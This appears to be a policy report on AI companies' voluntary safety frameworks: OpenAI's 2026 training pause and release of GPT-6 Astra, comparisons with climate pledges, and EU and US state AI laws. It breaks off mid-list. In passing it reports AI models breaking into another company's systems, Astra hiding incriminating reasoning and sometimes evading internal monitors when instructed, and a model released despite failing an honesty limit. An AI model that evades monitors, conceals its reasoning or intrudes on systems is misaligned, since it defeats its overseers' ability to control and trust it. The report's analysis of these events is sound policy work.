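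Holding back the largest run probably did little to delay Astra itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it held back for longer were for future versions of the model. The version it was preparing to sell came out 27 days after the first warning and two days after OpenAI formally rated it Critical. Selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers got it first (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it over the following week (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, 2026).

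OpenAI published a lot of evidence for its decision to release Astra. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

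Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI weighed these findings and released the model, as its framework allows. The framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders can check whether the company followed its procedure but not whether the result was safe enough.

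OpenAI did not meet the expectation, stated in its 2025 framework, that it would update the document before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definition. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the update was needed because the 2025 text details the safeguards for a High model and leaves those for a Critical one to be worked out. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it.

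### Whether the framework caused the pause

In its announcements, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to two separate developments, the break-in and the Astra result. It helps to consider which measures each would have led to on its own.

The two-week pause seems to have come mostly from the break-in. In its September account, OpenAI says the pause began after that incident and was meant to strengthen the systems used for training. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) also presents the pause as a response to the attack. The models involved were Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more advanced, unreleased model. The framework calls for a halt in development only at the Critical level, which OpenAI had not assigned to either model. Whatever its policy required, OpenAI had plenty of reasons to stop and fix its security after letting its own software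 break into another business.

The measures specific to Astra are better evidence that the framework mattered. On 7 August, the day it announced the possible Critical rating, OpenAI extended its monitoring from Astra's training and tests to every use of the model with tools. It also began encrypting stored copies of Astra and required the model to pass safety tests before staff could use it widely. The break-in may have made these steps easier to approve, but the timing of the monitoring rule fits the threshold much better than the break-in. OpenAI had set that threshold years earlier, before it knew which product a Critical rating would delay.

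OpenAI has an interest in crediting its framework, because acting on a rule written in advance looks more responsible than reacting to an embarrassment. The company stressed to reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up a unilateral commitment, arguing that acting alone might do no good.

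Politicians may also have influenced the decision. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, describes lawmakers calling for new measures after the security incidents and outlines a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A company facing that prospect has reason to show that it can restrain itself, even without a framework. California law had also begun to require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In a separate document issued in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets such laws and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. It is therefore unclear whether ignoring the halt clause would have broken the law, but the company's lawyers would have had to take the clause seriously.

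OpenAI held back another model within a month. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported at the end of September that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. The company therefore remained cautious after Astra's release, but a second delay so soon after the break-in doesn't help distinguish the framework's influence from that of public alarm.

Without the framework, OpenAI would probably still have paused training after the break-in. It would probably also have released Astra somewhat sooner, with less monitoring, and the public might not have learned about the model's abilities until it went on sale.

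## Which findings about climate pledges apply to AI companies

OpenAI's pause is a single case that followed an embarrassing break-in, so it is weak evidence of what AI safety pledges usually achieve. Climate and pollution pledges have a much longer record. They seem more likely to change conduct under six conditions, and AI companies largely meet only one, control over what they promise. But a company racing its rivals to build powerful software is in a very different position from a mayor who runs a bus fleet, and some findings apply to AI companies better than others.

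### Six conditions for a useful pledge

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence | Do AI companies meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable outcome | The 33/50 programme had a numerical target and a better record than Responsible Care, which had none | Fairly weak, because studies of 33/50 disagree | Seldom; outsiders can check whether a document exists, but rarely a level of risk |
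| Data from outside the pledger | About 70% of EU authorities with approved first-phase Covenant plans had no usable later inventory | Strong that failures go unseen without it; weak that it changes conduct by itself | Mostly not; companies report on themselves |
| Entry conditions | Hinku requires a council vote and a working group, and its members' emissions were an estimated 3.1% lower | Weak, because keener places may choose stricter networks | Barely; eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a safety framework by December 2025 |
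| Control over what is promised | Copenhagen's target depended on a carbon capture plant that it could not fund alone | Moderate; several cases agree, but they are only cases | Yes for training and release, less so for security |
| A cost of leaving | Six large American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025 and faced no penalty | Good that leaving is usually cheap; weak that a higher cost would help | Only a cost to reputation |
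| A credible regulatory threat | Coglianese and Nash link the most effective programmes to community pressure and regulatory threats | Moderate, because a threat to a whole industry leaves no comparison group | Partly; the threat is weak in Washington and stronger in Europe and California |

None of the studies used for the table tested all six conditions, and the programmes differ in many other ways. The conditions are therefore more useful for spotting a weak pledge than for predicting how much a strong one will achieve.

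AI companies have less control over security than over what they train and sell. Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of Anthropic's new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that people generally took the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models became dangerous enough. He says Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach that point within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Like Copenhagen with its carbon capture plant, Anthropic had promised something it probably couldn't deliver alone.

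Companies lose little when they abandon a voluntary pledge. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how Google promised in 2018, after its staff protested against a military project, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic lost some goodwill over the first of these, but nobody could make it reverse the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked at length how far the company had broken its promises, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that some people lost trust in its commitments.

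The prospect of regulation seems to have some effect inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of recent research, describes several studies in which staff cited current and expected rules to win money and support for responsible AI work. Those studies show how staff persuaded their companies, but they don't show that the products became safer.

The threat of legislation is weak in Washington. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when AI executives visited the White House in September 2026. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described technology executives asking for rules that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide. Companies that make promises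 to avoid laws, as they do in Segerson and Miceli's model, might still ask for regulation because they may want a law that also binds their rivals. They can also call for regulation in general while opposing a particular bill.

Joining a programme can also reduce the pressure that made joining worthwhile. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, which studies the chemical industry to draw lessons for AI, cites research showing that programme members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones.

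Making the consequences of a broken promise more severe can backfire when the company does its own measuring. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A city that had to close its power stations whenever its own emissions inventory was too high would face the same pressure. Severe consequences are therefore much safer when someone outside the company collects the data.

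### Companies that compete

The record of cities could make AI companies' promises look more durable than they are, because cities don't face the same competition. A town that insulates its schools doesn't lose residents to a dirtier town next door, but an AI company that stops training for six months may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that carries on. Chemical companies and banks compete too, though, and most of their programmes also changed little, so allowing for competition doesn't alter the general finding much. It is a reason for extra pessimism about promises to pause, which harm a company most when its rivals are close.

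How much a promise can do about this depends on what rival companies want. Wildeford calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners. Karnofsky strongly disagrees. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. One way to read this is that these companies would rather race than have everyone hold back. The invented payoffs below show why that preference matters (higher is better).

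| | Prisoner's dilemma: A | Prisoner's dilemma: B | B prefers a race: A | B prefers a race: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. An agreement to hold back, with a penalty of 2 for breaking it, would solve the problem. Racing would then yield 4 − 2 = 2 against a careful rival, less than the 3 from holding back, and 1 − 2 = −1 against a racing rival, less than the 0 from holding back. Both companies would sign. But if B gets 2 from racing and only 1 from joint restraint, it won't sign, and only a rule it can't refuse would hold it back.

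*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a more elaborate model of an AI race. In this model, punishing all risky behaviour can do harm, while agreements that companies are free to join, with sanctions for signers who break them, lead to good outcomes in every version of a short race. Much of the benefit comes from the sanctions, which AI companies' pledges lack, so the result supports voluntary entry more than it supports voluntary pledges.

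Competition can raise standards. Williams and Freund point to a clause in Anthropic's new policy under which the company will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Unlike OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, this one lets a careful competitor raise other companies' standards, though it doesn't cover safeguards that cost much more.

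### Counting something other than tonnes

A city can measure its emissions against a limit, but AI companies have no agreed unit of safety, and years of testing may not show whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after further work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

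Emissions figures are less reliable than they look, however, as Copenhagen's change of accounting method showed. And an AI company can write a number into its policy. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

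Anyone could see that a score of 71.9 exceeded xAI's limit of 50, but the limit didn't stop the release. A score one point under the limit could mean that xAI had made the model more honest or only that it had tuned the model to pass. Companies can also dispute what their policies mean. In February 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cyberattacks but didn't apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and no independent body could settle the question before the release.

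*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that three kinds of verification are blocked under pure self-regulation because each needs a trusted outside party. Better technology alone won't remove that need, but an industry could meet it by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

### When one failure is enough

If one city in five misses its climate target, the world still gets the cuts made by the other four. With AI, a single failure could outweigh everyone else's good conduct. Suppose four companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers it only to 5.2%, while halving the risk at the careless company alone lowers it to 2.9%. Yet the five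 companies' average compliance score would probably rise more when the four careful companies improve.

This is a good reason to distrust averages, such as the 53% that Wang and colleagues found for the White House commitments, but a weaker reason to ignore the climate record, which also contains evidence about which promises get broken. Copenhagen and Scotland both made the easier cuts, then missed or dropped the target that required harder ones. The promises that are hardest to keep are also the ones that matter most for a dangerous AI model, so the comparison is more worrying than the average scores suggest.

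The usual way to improve voluntary rules is to start gently and tighten them after failures. Wildeford notes that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but that nobody would be left to pass a law after a disaster that killed everyone. Von Knebel is more hopeful. Responsible Care grew stricter over time, and its security code influenced federal rules for protecting chemical plants from terrorists. He takes this as a reason to introduce AI standards soon, even weak ones, but warns that weak standards can give a false sense of security.

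The AI industry has had some failures it could learn from, such as the break-ins of summer 2026, which were serious but not catastrophic. OpenAI tightened its security within weeks of them. But the industry can't count on an early warning of every danger. A manager at the chemical industry's association said that a programme like Responsible Care needed a review every five to seven years, and AI changes faster than chemical plants do. ChatGPT didn't exist five years before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

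The small number of AI companies creates a different problem. The C40 study included 43 member cities and still couldn't rule out a 4% effect, so no statistical method will produce a reliable estimate from a dozen companies. The best alternative is to study each company closely and look at timing, as with OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra. That can show that a framework probably influenced one decision, but not how often frameworks influence decisions. The small number also has an advantage, because each leading company knows that its failure could bring regulation on all of them. It therefore has less reason to leave the work to others than a small utility had in 1995.

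### What AI companies have that mayors lack

The best reason to expect more of AI pledges than of city pledges is that an AI company can stop a training run on its own authority, as OpenAI did in August 2026, while a mayor who promises clean electricity depends on whoever runs the grid. The main counterargument, which Gallagher recounts, was made by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht in 2024. They argued that AI companies have little choice but to maximise profits, because training runs cost billions of dollars and the investors and computing suppliers that pay for them won't tolerate promises that interfere with returns. If they are right, a chief executive can stop a run but can seldom keep it stopped for long. OpenAI's pause is consistent with either view, since the company did pause but resumed its largest run within the month.

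The leading AI companies are also few enough to watch one another, and they have some reason to. According to von Knebel, Dow Canada found in the early 1980s that people within six kilometres of its plants judged Dow on its own conduct, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Most people live far from any AI laboratory, so one company's accident could easily damage the others' reputations. The chemical companies had the same incentive but still didn't expel members that fell short.

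AI companies' conduct is also hard to see until they release something. In February 2026 Google updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, Google said its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out others. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher infers that users had been using an entirely new model all along. Outsiders noticed because the test scores were public, but they would have had no such clue about a model that Google used only internally.

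A published framework also gives people inside a company something to cite. Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from many teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes the company wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without a public policy. When staff considered granting a customer an exemption, somebody often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. He isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort. He is describing a programme he belongs to, as were the C40 members who said the network made them act faster, but he gives enough detail about how it worked to make the claim plausible.

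*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) suggests that even a commitment made for marketing can give employees leverage. That leverage was limited at Google. Staff protests led to its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, but Google later dismissed employees who protested against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and then dropped the promise.

The wording of a commitment can also get weaker when a law makes it enforceable. Gallagher reports that just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that was much vaguer than its main policy.

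### Where the published arguments disagree

Hermle and Leicht predicted that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The prediction was right about this promise, the most burdensome one, but too broad about the rest. According to Williams and Freund, the company kept all its existing protections.

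Karnofsky concedes to critics that he doesn't believe any frontier AI company will pause or significantly slow its development because of a voluntary policy. He still defends using frameworks to set ambitious but achievable goals, and compares this to a runner who goes faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Climate pledges offer only mixed support for this view. The Covenant's modest targets were easier to meet, but among its smaller towns the size of the target was unrelated to the size of the emissions cut.

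Williams and Freund reach a similar view by a different route. They set out what Anthropic could have done if it couldn't make a model safe enough:

- It could have paused and fallen behind.
- It could have used the exception in its old policy, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk it was adding.
- It could drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers.

They prefer the last, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks this is a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation.

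Early supporters of AI companies' safety frameworks did not expect them to be enough on their own. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that even preliminary policies reduce risk by creating urgency but are no substitute for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise argues that self-regulation alone probably won't be enough, but predicts that it will help build the institutions that formal rules would need.

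There is also a more practical dispute over who should write the standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says some researchers favour outside audits as a remedy. Gallagher thinks audits will achieve little if companies still write the rules. The chemical industry's experience supports this, because certification had no discernible effect on emissions when the codes didn't require any particular cut. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards under government supervision, as in American accounting. Gallagher also reports the contrary view of Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and wants technologists to lead. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards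 Seriously*, favour voluntary standards written through an open process with many participants, which they call a "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider fixed guardrails unrealistic for AI. They propose management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to manage its own risks but leaves it some freedom over how. Coglianese also co-wrote both of the reviews of voluntary environmental programmes mentioned earlier. The proposal resembles Responsible Care with legal force. It would cover companies that refuse to take part in a voluntary programme, but it could repeat Responsible Care's other weakness if regulators check only that a company has a process for managing risk.

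The most favourable lessons come from other industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who look to nuclear power for lessons on domestic safety rules are also generally optimistic.

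These findings are compatible with the poor record of chemical companies and banks. A crash hurts the airline at once, and the accident at Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear operator in the country. Regulators could also ground planes and close plants. A bank that lends to a coal company, however, bears little of the resulting harm. An AI company loses customers when its product is faulty, as an airline does, but like the bank it bears little of the harm when a stranger uses its model to attack somebody else. AI companies are therefore more likely to keep voluntary promises about reliability than about misuse, unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

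## What governments can require of AI companies

To limit a building's emissions, a city needs legal authority, a meter, a reporting duty, an inspector and a penalty. Only the European Union has rough equivalents of all five for frontier AI companies, and even there the companies supply most of the measurements. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework but can't dictate how strict that framework should be. The US federal government has no general AI safety law.

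The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Legal authority | Measurement | Reporting duty | Inspector | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Mostly the company's own tests | Safety documents and serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand access to a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
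| California | SB 53, since January 2026 | The company's own tests and thresholds | Safety framework, a report with each new model, and critical incidents | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company's own tests and thresholds | Safety framework and incidents | A new state office, with no clear way to verify compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
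| Illinois | SB 315, signed in July 2026 | The company's own tests and thresholds | Safety framework, incidents and audit reports | Independent auditors, once a year | $3 million |
| US federal government | No general law; export controls in one case | None required | None required | Government testers, if a company lets them in | None for breaking a safety framework |

### Europe's powers

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it has its headquarters. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

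The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show that they meet the duties in another way. Signatories write a safety framework and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to a pause commitment. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

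Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company that refuses. No American state has comparable powers. But the AI Act doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a model, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories in California. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months and does not appear to have announced a fine under them.

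Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI, in some cases until August 2028. The amendment also clarified the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

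- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, and comply with it
- publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury

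The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most of the events it lists as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the law may not have required a report.

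The law covers models based on the computing power used to train them. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less, some dangerous models will fall outside the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue:

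$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California could fine a company for several violations at once, but it would take 600 violations to match the European maximum. If obeying its framework meant delaying a profitable model by a month, the company would probably save money by paying the fine, although it would also have to consider the publicity.

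No inspector checks whether a company is following its framework. The closest substitute is the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. But these employees can report only what they see, and the law doesn't protect everyone who might see a problem.

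Researchers also won't be able to use the reports to compare individual AI companies, as the Toxics Release Inventory let them compare individual chemical plants. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards in its framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

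The case shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a company's own framework. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, and vague wording would help OpenAI.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can ask a court to decide whether OpenAI complied. Environmental groups were able to sue New York State over its missing climate rules, but an AI watchdog can only complain to the state. California does not appear to have announced a penalty over this release or any other. This is little evidence that OpenAI complied, since investigations can take years and the state does not have to announce them.

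### From company policy to legal duty

California's SB 53 made companies' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. In the law's findings, the legislature notes that major developers had voluntarily made these frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Williams and Freund trace New York's RAISE Act and the European rules to the same company frameworks.

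Some of the content was lost on the way. The table compares SB 53 with the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Promised | Required |
| Following it | Promised | Required, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Halting if the risk is too high | Promised "in the extreme" | Required only if the company's framework includes it |
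| Changing the framework | Allowed, with a public explanation | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days |

The law improved on the promises. It binds every company above the thresholds, including those that never signed anything, and a company that ignores its own framework now faces legal risk. But the law also makes a strict framework riskier to publish than a vague one, because a vague one contains little that a company could violate. Scotland's ministers needed a vote in parliament to drop their 2030 climate target, whereas an AI company can remove a promise on its own and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

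Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave competition as the main reason, and there is no evidence that the law played a part. The company presented its new Risk Reports as an improvement, but they seem less voluntary given that, as Williams and Freund note, their contents are broadly consistent with what companies are already expected to submit under California law and the European code. Unlike California's confidential quarterly summaries, however, the Risk Reports are public.

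Later bills have copied this design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on laws built around published safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the framework duties in a federal draft from June 2026 closely match those in state law. Companies' 2023 policies have therefore shaped American AI law more than any measured level of safety has.

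### New York and Illinois

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 went beyond requiring publication and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers as California's and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. It applies from 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet had a chance to enforce it.

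The law firm Cooley (2026) lists what the California and New York laws have in common: a framework, transparency reports, assessments of catastrophic risk, incident reports, and enforcement by the attorney general. Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a company follows its own framework.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires leading AI developers to have independent auditors check each year whether they comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditors' reports go to a state agency and the attorney general. Nair, in *Illinois Built Mandatory AI Safety Audits While Washington Builds Voluntary Frameworks*, gives the maximum fine as $3 million and warns that Congress could override the law before the first audits take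 place.

The public would have learned more from the audits about the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone other than OpenAI would have had to interpret the framework. But auditors check a company against rules it wrote itself, which is much the same weakness as in Responsible Care's audits. Illinois adds a fine, which Responsible Care lacked, but a company with modest standards can still pass the audit.

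An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 required audits, but only from 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that could help that industry develop. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as setting up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. But SB 53 still doesn't require frontier companies to hire evaluators or auditors.

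### Washington's powers and the state laws

Federal testing of AI models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets companies give the government a model for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before its planned release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out requiring a licence before release.

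That same month, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The government can therefore restrict a model suddenly, even without an AI safety law. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, not how its developer tests it, so they are a poor substitute for safety rules. Faegre Drinker reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the restrictions as a reason to create more predictable procedures.

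Hassabis proposed a new testing body that the AI industry would pay for. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Tests could be voluntary at first, and passing them might later become a condition for selling a model in the United States. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Such a body would be more like the nuclear industry's self-regulatory institute, which had a regulator's backing, than Responsible Care, which did not.

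The federal government has put more effort into removing state rules than into writing its own. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) describes Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides the states. An attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws failed in 2025.

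A second attempt came in June 2026 with the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would put binding requirements on large frontier developers but impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. States could still regulate how people use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For catastrophic risks, though, they would lose the more important part of their authority, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

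Cities have even less authority. SB 53 cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can't write its own. Berkeley was in much the same position with its gas ban, though it was federal law, not state law, that overrode the city.

### What regulators still lack

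Regulators can't write an AI safety rule like Tokyo's limits on tonnes of carbon dioxide, because there is no agreed unit of safety. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risk and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist.

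American regulators also have no inspectors with a right to see unreleased models. The Illinois auditors come closest, but they check whether a company follows its framework and don't have to run tests of their own choosing. A company can hide a problem from even a careful auditor if it controls what the auditor sees.

Under the laws passed so far, no state can order a company to hold back a dangerous model. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has instead sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Even if Florida succeeds, the restriction would apply only to OpenAI.

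In September 2026, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, and other organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to fill most of these gaps (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set enforceable safety standards, require independent audits and let states go further. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments, which fits the evidence on the White House and Seoul promises.

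### Permits for data centres

State and local governments have strong powers over the data centres that AI companies need. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a 20-megawatt threshold, but she had not signed it by early August. California passed seven laws in September on data centres' use of energy and water.

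A data center permit resembles a municipal mandate in most ways. The state has clear authority over the site, can meter its power use, and can stop construction. But the permit controls the building's size and location, not what happens on the computers inside. A company that can't build in New York can rent computing power in Texas and train the same model with the same safeguards. If enough states refused permits, the shortage might slow the whole industry, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike. A state could in theory make safety tests a condition of a permit, though a company could avoid the condition by building elsewhere. Neither New York's order nor California's laws appear to include such a condition.

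### The proposals of autumn 2026

California has proposed the most complete set of powers. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. As described in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), they would allow the state to:

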